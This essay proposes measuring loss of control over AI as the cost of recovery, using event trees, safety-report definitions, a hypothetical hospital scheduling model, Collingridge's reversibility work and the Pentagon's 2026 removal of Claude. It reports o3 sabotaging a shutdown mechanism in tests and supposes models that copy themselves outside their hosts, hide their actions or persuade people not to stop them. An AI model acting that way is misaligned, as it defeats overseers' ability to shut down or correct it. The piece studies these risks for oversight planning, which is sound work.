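# Cost of recovery as a measure of lost control over AI systems

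## Why loss of control over AI is usually treated as yes or no

Loss of control over an AI system means that people can no longer reliably direct it, correct it or shut it down. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. It has returned with general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, increasingly without a person approving each step. Such a system might resist control, for instance by concealing what it does or by copying itself to other machines. People can also lose control without any resistance from the system, by handing over so many decisions that they stop checking them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, reports that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while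 others think they could end in human extinction.

Lawmakers have started to write loss of control into rules. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite California's Senate Bill 53, which lists it among the critical safety incidents developers must identify and report, and a European code of practice, which treats it as a risk they must assess.

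Most work on loss of control over AI treats it as something that either happens or does not. Another approach is to measure the cost of recovery, which is the least money, time and harm to bystanders it would take for people to stop or correct the system with a stated probability of success. This cost can rise for years before anyone would say that control was gone, and it can differ enormously between two systems that get the same yes-or-no verdict. Still, there are decent reasons to treat loss of control as yes or no, and several of them come from the way engineers analyse accidents.

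### End states and event trees

An accident has no natural end point. For example, a broken pipe can cause a reactor to overheat, which forces a town to evacuate and leads to decades of lawsuits. To estimate how often such accidents will happen, an analyst needs a defined outcome to count, so they end the sequence at some outcome and classify it. That outcome is called the end state.

The standard tool for this is the event tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the nuclear industry. The tree starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant. The analyst goes through the safety systems and operator actions in order, splits the tree at each one into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails, and gives each branch a probability. Every path ends in a classified outcome, such as "safe shutdown" or "core damage". Multiplying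 the yearly frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a path gives that path's frequency, and adding up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage gives the frequency of core damage. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of the method.

Here is a small tree for an AI system, with numbers invented for illustration. Ten times a year, an AI agent at some company starts work that nobody authorised. Monitoring catches nine of the ten before anything comes of it. For the one that gets through, the operator's shutdown command works 95 times in 100. If the command fails, the company that hosts the agent tries to cut it off, and succeeds nine times in ten. The path on which everything fails then has a frequency of

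$$10 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005 \text{ per year,}$$

or once in 200 years. An analyst with two end states reports 0.005 a year for "control lost" and 9.995 a year for "control kept".

Most of the 9.995 are cases that monitoring caught at once, but the figure also includes the 0.045 a year in which the host had to step in. The host might have needed ten minutes, or it might have needed four months and taken down a hospital's records on the same machines. The tree is the same either way, because its branches show only whether a step worked, not how long it took or what else it disrupted.

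An analyst can draw as many end states as the problem needs. Two are a natural choice for a reactor, because core damage is a physical condition that inspectors can eventually see. Loss of control over AI has no comparable physical condition to inspect. Classical risk assessment also assumes that analysts can list in advance the ways a system fails. Jackson and colleagues find this a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. The probabilities on the tree's branches are then mostly judgement, so the assessment depends heavily on how the end state is defined, which is the one part of the tree an analyst can settle by decision.

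### What counts as having lost control

Three definitions matter here, and they disagree about whether control has to be gone for good.

The broadest definition comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who chaired the groups behind its safety chapter. According to the European Commission, that chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The code's definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, covers the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". As Stix and colleagues observe, it does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. It also sets no minimum duration, so read literally, it applies even if a company is unable to shut down its model for only a day.

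The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a stricter definition. In its scenarios, one or more general-purpose systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Tuesday's company would not meet this definition if its engineers knew roughly what to try next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still used the phrase in July 2026.

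The second edition of the safety report, from February 2026, changed the condition so that systems must operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". (The glossary keeps the older wording, so the change may be less deliberate than it looks.) The older phrase, "no clear path", is about what people know, whereas "extremely costly" is about what they would have to give up. Suppose the only way to stop a system is to switch off the electricity supply of a whole region, and everyone knows it. The path is clear, so the 2025 wording arguably excludes this case, while the 2026 wording includes it. Or suppose nobody can locate a stray process that, once found, could be stopped with a single command. The older wording fits that case better.

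So the most recent of the three definitions already includes cost, but it doesn't specify an amount. Bengio and colleagues don't attach a sum of money, a number of days or a number of people harmed to "extremely". They also leave open whose costs count, though a sum that would bankrupt a start-up might be negligible to a government.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the 2026 wording and makes "extremely costly" versus "impossible" recovery the first division in his scheme for handling incidents, ahead of the classes of response. Extremely costly cases call for a plan to contain the system and remove the threat. No such plan would help in impossible cases, so the effort has to go into preventing them. But he also argues that preparation can move a scenario from one category to the other. For example, human-controlled physical shutdown switches on energy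 infrastructure might turn an impossible recovery into an extremely costly one. If that is right, "impossible" describes a system together with the defences around it at a given date, and someone could shift the boundary by spending money beforehand. A movable boundary is a problem for defining loss of control as a fixed end state, but much less of a problem for measuring it as a cost, which people expect to change.

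### A scale of named steps

An obvious fix is to add levels between "fine" and "lost". Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) do this in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, which is to choose signs that would come before the event and watch for them. Their signs are seven kinds of behaviour, including deceiving operators, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. They use the evidence for these behaviours to rate the state of the world on a scale from 0 to 5.

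| Level | Name | Evidence that puts the world there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Low | Signs only in research settings or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same sign |
| 3 | High | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two signs together in one system |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
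| 5 | Emergency | Compromised control mechanisms, corrections that have no effect, harm at scale |

The schema also has a threshold above which people can no longer restore systems to a safe state "without destructive measures", which is close to a statement about the cost of recovery. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level the world has reached.

Governments use named levels for terrorism and military readiness because they are easy to communicate. An official who hears "orange" can look up what to do. But such a scale only ranks the levels and doesn't show how far apart they are. Going from 3 to 4 might mean that recovery has become twice as expensive or a thousand times as expensive. A level also can't be compared with the price of a safeguard to decide whether the safeguard is worth buying. A quantity would show the size of a change, including changes within a level,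 and could be compared with that price.

A bigger problem here is that, up to level 4, the levels mostly track how AI systems behave and how often, and hardly at all how difficult the situation would be to undo. In one experiment that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a task in a sealed-off environment and then tried to shut that environment down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. That result belongs on the scale, but ending the experiment presumably took the researchers almost no effort. By contrast, if half the hospitals in a country came to rely on a system that had never misbehaved, its behaviour would contribute nothing above level 0, however painful it would be to withdraw. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that by level 4 the systems may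 already be in use at scale.

### The case for a yes/no end state, and the complaint

People keep the yes/no version partly because it can be defined clearly. Two analysts who agree on a definition can sort the same scenarios and compare results. They can also add up how often one end state occurs across different causes. A forecaster can give a probability for an event that will either occur or not, but a forecast of "a moderately worrying amount of control loss" would be hard to score. A strict definition also keeps people from applying the term too broadly. Stix and colleagues, who themselves separate three degrees of loss of control, worry that vague definitions will lead people to raise false alarms over lesser events, and that the public will then stop listening.

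The strongest reason for treating loss of control as yes or no is that it keeps attention on the worst outcome. If humanity ends up permanently sidelined, measuring the cost of recovery looks like a category mistake, and a risk register full of moderate harms could easily distract from the entry that matters most. This argument has some merit, but it works only if the end state really is the worst outcome, and irreversibility alone does not guarantee that. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that an irreversible loss of control over some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* gives the analogy of computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, nearly irreversibly, without causing the internet to collapse. An analyst who wants to track extinction would do better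 to name extinction as the end state.

Despite these merits, a yes/no end state draws several complaints. One is that the answer stays "no" until control is lost, and by then the easier options for recovery are gone. Analysts can get earlier warning by estimating the probability of losing control and tracking it over time, as event trees are meant to be used, but that probability doesn't measure how much disruption keeping control would cause. Suppose the invented company with the rogue agent spends two years rebuilding its billing and customer service around that agent. The shutdown command still works 95 times in 100, and the host still succeeds nine times in ten, so the frequency of "control lost" stays at 0.005 a year. But a successful shutdown, which once took up an afternoon, now stops the company from charging its customers for a month.

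Another part of the complaint is that nobody can observe the end state directly. "No clear path to regaining control" is a claim about every possible path. To establish it, people would have to try each recovery action or rule it out, and they have little reason to try while a system seems to behave. A model that shuts down in a drill may not do so outside one, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests. The Singapore researchers concede that assessing loss of control is still far more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. Measuring the cost of recovery would not remove the uncertainty about how a model behaves under pressure, but people can time some components of that cost, such as a hospital's switch to another system.

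The plainest objection to a yes-or-no definition is that a system that takes an hour to stop can get the same verdict as one that takes a year. Both might count as lost under the European wording if operators could not reliably stop them in the meantime. The "no clear path" wording would exclude both, as long as the year-long route was clear from the start. Choosing a different definition would not help much, because any single cut-off puts very different cases on the same side.

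*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control "is not a binary state". One group can lose control while another still has it, and people can lose it at a minor level while keeping it at a more important one. In the invented tree, for example, the operator's shutdown command fails but the host can still cut the agent off. The paper's argument supports treating control as a matter of degree, but it does not single out cost as the scale to use. The paper also defines control very broadly, as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which covers much more than stopping or correcting a machine.

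Can anyone estimate the cost of regaining control of an AI system early and accurately enough that people would make better decisions with the estimate than with a yes or no?

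## What the cost of recovery is and how to define it

To estimate the cost of recovery, analysts first have to specify what counts as recovery, what people could do to achieve it, how sure they want to be that it will work, and how long they can wait. Two analysts who specify these differently will get different figures for the same system, even if neither has made a mistake. A claim such as "it would cost a billion dollars to regain control" can therefore be true only for a particular set of these choices.

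### Building the definition

The recovered state is the condition in which people would agree that they have control again. They might reach it by stopping the system, so that no copy of it runs anywhere, by correcting it, so that it keeps running but behaves differently, or by replacing it, so that something else does its work. The choice matters a great deal, because an operator could need a minute to stop a model and two months to replace it.

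If the recovered state is "replaced", someone also has to decide how close the substitute must be to the original. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats this as a matter of how much weight people give to getting the identical thing back and how much to getting something that performs the same function. For software that allocates hospital beds, nearly all the weight is on function. Someone who has talked to the same companion chatbot for three years might put more weight on identity, and for that person any replacement would carry a high cost of recovery.

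The next step is to list the recovery actions. Gruetzemacher ranks the drastic ones by the damage they would do, from measures that disrupt at most one data centre, through shutting down cloud regions and cutting networks, to shutting down power and production. He expects the last of these to disrupt medical, food and water supplies for billions of people. The list should also include milder actions, such as withdrawing a model from one customer or retraining it.

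Some of these actions only contain a system. If engineers cut a network to stop a system from spreading, it may start up again as soon as they reconnect the network. Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to remove the threat before they relax containment. For the cost of recovery, this means that the bill for containment keeps growing every day until someone has finished the removal. (He notes that leaving containment in place for good would also work, though he doubts anyone would choose it.)

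Each action then gets a price, a duration, an estimate of collateral damage and a probability of success. The probability should be the chance that the action works in the situations where people would need it. Withdrawing a well-behaved model almost always works, but people mostly want to withdraw models that have done something alarming, such as copying themselves to other machines, and those may be harder to withdraw.

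Now let $A$ be the list of actions. For each action $a$, let $K(a)$ be what it costs, including collateral damage, and let $\pi(a,T)$ be the probability that it brings the system to the recovered state within time $T$. The cost of recovery is

$$C(p,T) = \min\{K(a) : a \in A,\ \pi(a,T) \ge p\}.$$

$C$ is the cost of the least costly action that restores control with probability at least $p$ within time $T$. If no action qualifies, $C$ is infinite and the system is irrecoverable at that probability and deadline, which puts it at the top of the same scale as other systems. $C$ never falls as $p$ rises, because a higher $p$ can only rule out actions, and it never rises with $T$, because more time can only make more actions qualify.

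Whether $C$ is infinite also depends on which actions are on the list. Physical shutdown switches, for example, would add an action and might make $C$ finite. The list can get shorter, for instance when the last people who know how to do the job by hand retire.

### Four hundred hospitals

In a hypothetical example, a model schedules operations, beds and staff in 400 hospitals. Auditors discover that it has been moving some patients down the waiting lists for no medical reason, and that copies of it are running on rented servers outside the hospitals. The hospitals want to replace it within 60 days. In the recovered state, another system does the scheduling and no copy of the old model can interfere.

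Replacing the model costs \$2 million a site, or \$800 million. Meanwhile the hospitals treat fewer patients. The lost service is worth \$5 million a day at the start and falls evenly to zero over the 60 days, so it comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 60 \times \$5\text{ million} = \$150\text{ million}.$$

The total is \$0.95 billion. The analysts put the chance of success at 0.90, because a copy on an outside server might still have working passwords. Closing the outside hosting services as well would add \$4 billion, mostly in losses to their other customers, and raise the chance to 0.99.

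| Required probability of success | Cheapest action that qualifies | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Withdraw and replace the model | \$0.95 billion |
| 0.95 | Withdraw and replace it, and close outside hosting | \$4.95 billion |
| 0.999 | None | Infinite |

Going from 0.90 to 0.95 multiplies the cost by more than five because the hospitals have no intermediate option to buy. The steps would be smaller with a longer list of actions.

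The hospitals in the bottom row are in the same situation as those in the top row. Their entry is infinite only because they want more certainty than any available action can provide. At $p = 1$, the cost of recovering almost any real system would be infinite, since hardly anything works with certainty. A figure for $C$ therefore means little without its $p$, and it helps to state the highest probability anyone can reach, which here is 0.99.

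The deadline matters as much. If the hospitals had to finish in 30 days, neither action would be fast enough, and $C$ would be infinite at 0.90 too. They could meet that deadline by changing the recovered state to "stopped", since they might be able to switch the model off in an afternoon. But their patients would still need scheduling, so the hospitals would still have to pay for a replacement and would lose service until it worked. Analysts have to count every cost an action causes, including those that arrive after the deadline, or they will underestimate the cost of reaching "stopped".

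The table also assumes that the hospitals commit to everything at the start. Suppose they could withdraw the model first and close outside hosting only if a copy turned up. Nine times in ten they would pay \$0.95 billion, and one time in ten \$4.95 billion, which averages \$1.35 billion for the same 0.99 chance of success. This plan works only if someone would notice a failed withdrawal in time to act on it. It also requires a decision about what "cost" means, because the average is \$1.35 billion but the hospitals might need \$4.95 billion. Finance has standard rules, called risk measures, for turning an uncertain loss into one figure, and *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (2017) sketches how to apply them to recovery. Someone comparing recovery with the price of a safeguard might reasonably use the average, while someone setting aside a reserve would want a figure nearer the maximum.

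### Harm, repair and willingness to pay

The \$0.95 billion excludes the harm to patients whom the model had already moved down the waiting lists. That harm may be far larger than the cost of replacing the model, but the hospitals can't avoid it by choosing one recovery action over another. If analysts included it, a system that had done severe damage but that anyone could unplug would appear hard to recover.

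$C$ also excludes harm that the model does during recovery, because the recovery action doesn't cause that harm and so it isn't collateral damage. The deadline $T$ limits it instead. If the model injures patients every day, the hospitals should choose a short $T$, which rules out actions that have a low $C$ only because they are slow.

Repairing past harm is also separate from regaining control. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, calls a technology reversible if people can stop developing and deploying it and can undo its undesirable outcomes. A country could close all its reactors and still have to manage radioactive waste for thousands of years. Similarly, the hospitals could regain full control of their schedules without being able to restore anyone's health. $C$ roughly covers Bergen's first condition, but allows correction as an alternative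 to stopping.

Whether recovery is worth the money is a separate question from how much it costs. If the hospitals would pay at most \$500 million to remove the model and removal costs more than that, they will keep it, but their decision doesn't raise the cost of removing it. Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities should take a drastic containment measure once the damage from an incident is about as large as the damage the measure would do. To apply this rule, authorities need separate estimates of both amounts of damage.

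### One figure or several

So far $K(a)$ has been a single sum of money, but recovery can also lead to deaths, which are hard to compare with money. Suppose that replacing the hospital model in 60 days would lead to 12 deaths from delayed treatment. A slower plan, in which the hospitals run the old and new systems side by side for 200 days, would cost \$1.6 billion and lead to 2 deaths. If the deadline allows both plans, which has the lower $K(a)$?

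The slower plan costs \$650 million more and avoids 10 deaths, or \$65 million for each death avoided. Analysts will disagree about which plan is cheaper if only some of them value preventing a death at more than that, even if they agree on every fact about the AI system. Verbruggen similarly considers cost-benefit analysis useful for simpler decisions but unreliable for complex ones, where the trade-offs that matter are not monetary.

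One way round this is to set a limit on deaths, as the definition already does for time. The analyst would then look for the least expensive action that succeeds with probability $p$, within time $T$, and with no more than a stated number of expected deaths. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but they choose it openly, and a reader who disagrees can ask for the figure at another limit. Converting everything into money is more convenient for ranking many systems, but even then it seems better to publish the separate figures as well, because readers can't work them out from the total.

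Time is both a deadline for recovery and part of its cost, since the hospitals lose some service on each day of disruption. An analyst who added a further charge for each day of delay would count that loss twice.

It also matters who pays. In the example, the hospitals pay the \$800 million, and patients bear much of the \$150 million in lost service. Most of the \$4 billion falls on businesses that rent servers from the same companies and may never have heard of the scheduling model. The developer's lost fees are savings for the hospitals, so they cancel out of the total. If the hospitals decided alone and considered only their own budgets, closing outside hosting would seem almost free. A developer deciding alone might resist even the cheap withdrawal, because the lost fees would be its main cost. The total is the right figure for society, but it doesn't predict what the hospitals or the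 developer would do.

### Earlier measures of reversibility

The idea that reversibility comes in degrees is much older than the current worry about AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, developed it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He started from what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but could not have foreseen the air pollution. Later they could measure the pollution, but other technologies had grown up around the car, a process Collingridge called entrenchment, and changing one meant changing many.

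Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting, so he advised people to prefer decisions that would be cheap to correct if they turned out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe his "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, which is the closest of his measures to $C$. His other measures were how long a remedy takes and how much worse off people are for having made the mistake. When nobody knows the control cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, since there is less to write off.

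Collingridge also listed warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. AI models only partly fit the list. Training an advanced model takes a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure, but a hospital can start using one quickly and without building anything. Judging by lead times alone, one might conclude that the hospital could stop using it just as quickly.

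Entrenchment is also political. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later restatement of the dilemma, groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and obstruct efforts to control it. A lawsuit by such a group would make a recovery action slower, more expensive or less likely to succeed.

Croy's main criticism of Collingridge also applies to $C$. He argues that the advice to choose the most correctable option is useless unless someone can estimate what correction would cost, and that nobody can do this in the early days of a technology. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. But Croy also thinks that ignorance is rarely complete, and points out that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. A hospital scheduling model is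 probably more like the electric car, since hospitals have changed software before, whereas a system with abilities that no earlier system had would be more like the car in 1908.

Verbruggen's scale runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as its absolute end. He proposes three variables: how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the action, and how far one thing can substitute for another. Once people have agreed on what counts as a substitute, he measures revocability by the cost of revoking the action, which depends on time. This measure is close to a cost curve, which plots $C$ against time as a system becomes more established.

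The nearest mathematical relative of $C$ comes from the study of lakes. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, considers a clear lake that farm fertiliser can turn murky. The amount of phosphorus in the water, $P$, changes according to

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = L - bP + r\,\frac{P^q}{m^q + P^q},$$

where $L$ is the phosphorus that people add each year and $b$ is the rate at which the lake loses it. The last term is phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water. It stays small while the lake is clear, then rises steeply towards a maximum of $r$, passing half of that when $P$ reaches $m$. The number $q$ sets how steep the rise is.

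The same equation gives three kinds of lake, depending on $b$. With $b = 2$, the lake loses phosphorus fast enough to clear again when farmers cut back. With $b = 0.8$, it clears only after they cut back well below the level at which it turned murky. With $b = 0.4$, the sediment keeps it murky even if they add no phosphorus.

Martin gives each possible course of events a cost. The cost is zero if the lake stays clear throughout and infinite if it is still murky at the deadline. Otherwise, it might be the number of years the water is murky, or how long farmers lose money. She defines resilience as one divided by the lowest possible cost, so a lake that nobody can restore in time has a resilience of zero. If several disturbances are possible, she uses the worst.

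The minimum, the deadline and the infinite value carry over to $C$. The main difference is that Martin leaves out what an institution spends on changing its controls, treating this as external to the lake. Doing the same for the hospitals would leave out the \$800 million for new software and count only the disruption. That may suit a study of a lake's resilience, but someone deciding whether to adopt an AI system needs to know the total cost.

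Her lake model also leaves out chance. *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* adds it by computing the highest probability of restoring the lake within a given time. In the hospital example, that probability would be 0.99. The lake must also reach a condition in which it will very likely stay clear for a long time. $C$ needs the same requirement, because hospitals that stop an AI model on Tuesday and find it running again on Friday have not recovered control of it.

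### Cases that strain the definition

Consider a system that anyone could stop with one command, at a cost of \$10,000, but whose faults nobody notices, so that it may go on doing damage for years. The value of $C$ depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when people set out to recover, $C$ is only \$10,000, because they could regain control cheaply if they tried. If it starts when the fault appears, noticing the fault becomes part of the recovery action. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone notices within a year, and audits costing \$3 million would raise this to 92%. Then $C$ at a probability of 0.90 and a deadline of one year is \$3.01 million, and without the audits it would be infinite.

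Collingridge would have started counting earlier, since he wanted mistakes to be easy to discover as well as to fix. Here $C$ includes only the costs after people set out to recover, because the chance of noticing a problem depends on how they monitor a system, while the cost of removing the system mostly doesn't. Measuring the two separately shows which of them needs work. But a low $C$ shouldn't reassure people who aren't monitoring the system, because they may not notice that they need to remove it.

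A system that persuades people not to stop it is harder to account for. If it talks a technician out of carrying out an order, the recovery action fails, and analysts can allow for that by lowering the probability of success. If it persuades the hospital's board never to give the order, the action is still available at the same cost, so $C$ doesn't change. Counting every form of reluctance as a cost would bring the analyst back to measuring willingness to pay, because boards are also reluctant to stop systems that work well.

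One partial remedy is to calculate $C$ for a named party that wants the system stopped. A health regulator, for example, might have to take the board to court, which takes money and time and may fail. This works as long as someone with the power to act remains unpersuaded. Gruetzemacher counts being "unable to collectively decide to shut them off" as a way of losing control by accident, and in the extreme case no such party is left. $C$ would then describe what people could do if they wanted to, which may no longer be the interesting question.

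The most familiar counterexample is the electricity grid. The cost of permanently switching off a national grid would be ruinous, yet nobody thinks that people have lost control of it. This suggests that $C$ measures how much people rely on something rather than whether they control it.

Stopping a power grid is the wrong recovered state for most problems with it. Engineers adjust its output and disconnect faulty lines all the time, so the cost of correcting it is low even though the cost of removing it is very high. Analysts should therefore report a separate $C$ for each recovered state that would solve the problem at hand. If nobody can reliably correct an AI system, it looks much less like the grid, because removing it is the only option left.

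This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the grid could conceivably have a fault that only removal would fix. The cost would be ruinous, and the grid would still be doing what people want. So a high $C$ doesn't by itself show that anyone has lost control. It has to be considered together with the chance that people will need to recover. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that removing the grid would cost \$2 trillion and that the chance of having to do so in a given year is one in a million. The expected cost is \$2 million a year. If removing the hospital model would cost \$4.95 billion and the chance of having to do so is one in 50, the expected cost is \$99 million a year. The hospital model is therefore the bigger worry, even though the grid would cost about 400 times as much to remove.

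Croy made the same point against Collingridge, arguing that mistakes may be rare or trivial, in which case it makes no sense to spend a lot on the ability to correct them. Collingridge had held that people could judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting what would happen to it. $C$ has the same advantage, at least for a given scenario, because a hospital can work out what a withdrawal would cost without knowing how likely it is to need one. But Croy is right that the hospital can't decide how much to spend on reducing that cost without some idea of the likelihood.

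Reliance and control are also less separate than the objection assumes. Chin and colleagues count the ability to change goals, as well as to achieve present ones, as part of being in control. They also allow that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems involved. On this view, a hospital that gets good schedules from a model it could never afford to remove is in control for now, but it has lost some of its ability to change its mind. $C$ measures that loss.

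The reply's weakness is that the chance of needing to recover is often harder to estimate than the cost. If that chance could be anywhere from one in 500 to one in five a year for the hospital model, the expected annual cost could range from about \$10 million to about \$1 billion, and refining the \$4.95 billion estimate would hardly narrow the range. It is therefore better to publish both the cost and the chance than only their product.

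## What is lost when a widely used AI system is removed

In the hospital example, replacing the scheduling model costs \$950 million. Of that, \$800 million pays for new systems, and patients lose \$150 million worth of service in the meantime. The two amounts have different causes, and one can be large when the other is almost zero.

### Replacement cost and running loss

The \$800 million comes from integration, which is how far people have built other software, procedures and approvals around a particular AI system. Engineers write prompts, the instructions that tell a model what to do, and adjust them until that model gives good answers. They connect the model to other programs that need its output in a certain format. A security office or regulator approves it, and the approval may not cover any other model. Staff learn where it tends to go wrong. Switching to a new model means redoing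 much of this work, which is a one-time cost to the organisation.

The \$150 million comes from dependence, which is how much people or organisations lose while the system is unavailable. This loss continues every day until a substitute works. Let $Y_0(t)$ be the value of what the hospitals would normally produce on day $t$ after the removal, and $Y(t)$ the value of what they actually produce. If output returns to normal on day $R$, the loss is

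$$D = \int_0^R \bigl(Y_0(t) - Y(t)\bigr)\,dt,$$

which is the area between the two lines on a graph. For the hospitals, it is a triangle of size $\tfrac{1}{2}hR$, with $h$ = \$5 million a day and $R$ = 60 days.

A real gap could have another shape. Output might collapse for a week, until people find a workaround, and then stay slightly low for a year. People can also make up some of the loss later. If the hospitals cancel operations in March and perform them in June, their June output is above normal, and analysts should subtract the excess from the loss. The result may still leave out harm to the patients who waited.

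An organisation can make the triangle smaller by lowering its height or shortening its base. Spare staff who take over some of the work lower the height. A substitute that engineers have already tested shortens the base. With more invented numbers for the same hospitals:

| Preparation | Loss on the first day | Days until normal | Lost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | \$5 million | 60 | \$150 million |
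| Spare schedulers who cover half the gap | \$2.5 million | 60 | \$75 million |
| A tested substitute on standby | \$5 million | 20 | \$50 million |
| Both | \$2.5 million | 20 | \$25 million |

The second row is realistic only if the schedulers still know how to do the job. Someone who last planned a week of operations by hand five years ago may cover much less than half the gap. Retained skills probably also shorten the wait for a new system, because people who can tell a good schedule from a bad one can test it faster.

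With the one-in-50 yearly chance of removal from the earlier example, a standby that would save \$100 million in lost service is worth \$2 million a year, or \$5,000 per hospital, which wouldn't buy much. The standby is worth more if it also covers ordinary outages, which happen far more often than removals, or if it lowers the replacement cost because engineers have already connected it to the hospitals' records.

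Integration also affects the running loss, because rewiring and approvals take time. Say the hospitals come to use the model for twice as much work, which doubles the first day's loss to \$10 million. They also connect twice as much software to it, which doubles the replacement cost to \$1.6 billion and the wait to 120 days. The lost service is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 120 \times \$10\text{ million} = \$600\text{ million},$$

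or four times what it was. The total goes from \$0.95 billion to \$2.2 billion. Real waits may not grow in proportion to integration, since several teams can work at once, but if they grow at all, the running loss rises faster than use does.

### The Pentagon removes Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, in what is probably the best-documented removal of an AI model from a large organisation. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic was the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, in late 2024. Until shortly before the removal, according to the article, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified networks. Staff used it to turn large amounts of unsorted information into readable intelligence. It also ran inside the Maven Smart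 System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting made by the software company Palantir.

The dispute was over terms of use. Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports how Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, came to worry about access. After the US raid on Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its AI in the operation, a question Anthropic has called routine. Michael wondered what would happen if the software stopped working in the next such fight, and told the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. By Michael's account, the leadership then realised it was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".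 Claude had by then been in use on classified networks for more than a year.

In mid-February, a senior official told reporters that cutting Anthropic off would require an "orderly replacement" (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth promised "a seamless transition" and announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, which stops military contractors from using its products (Ma, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, 2026). He said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for "no more than six months" (JD Supra, *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*). On 5 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,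 confirmed that the company had received the designation letter (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026).

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But engineers had to disconnect each integration separately, and any new model had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

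Maven needed more than a replacement model. Two people familiar with the matter told the Reuters reporters Jeans and Stone that it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Reuters could not determine how long that would take.

The estimates people gave in March were long. In a Reuters report in Air Force Times, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. One contractor said only that it could take months. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran.

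Staff felt some of the loss immediately. An official told Reuters that people were going back to tools such as Microsoft Excel for tasks they had given to Claude, like searching large datasets. Developers stood to lose the agents they had created to sift through data. Some staff delayed the switch because they were still building workflows with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. People who expect a system to come back have good reason to keep what they built around it, which makes the removal harder to finish.

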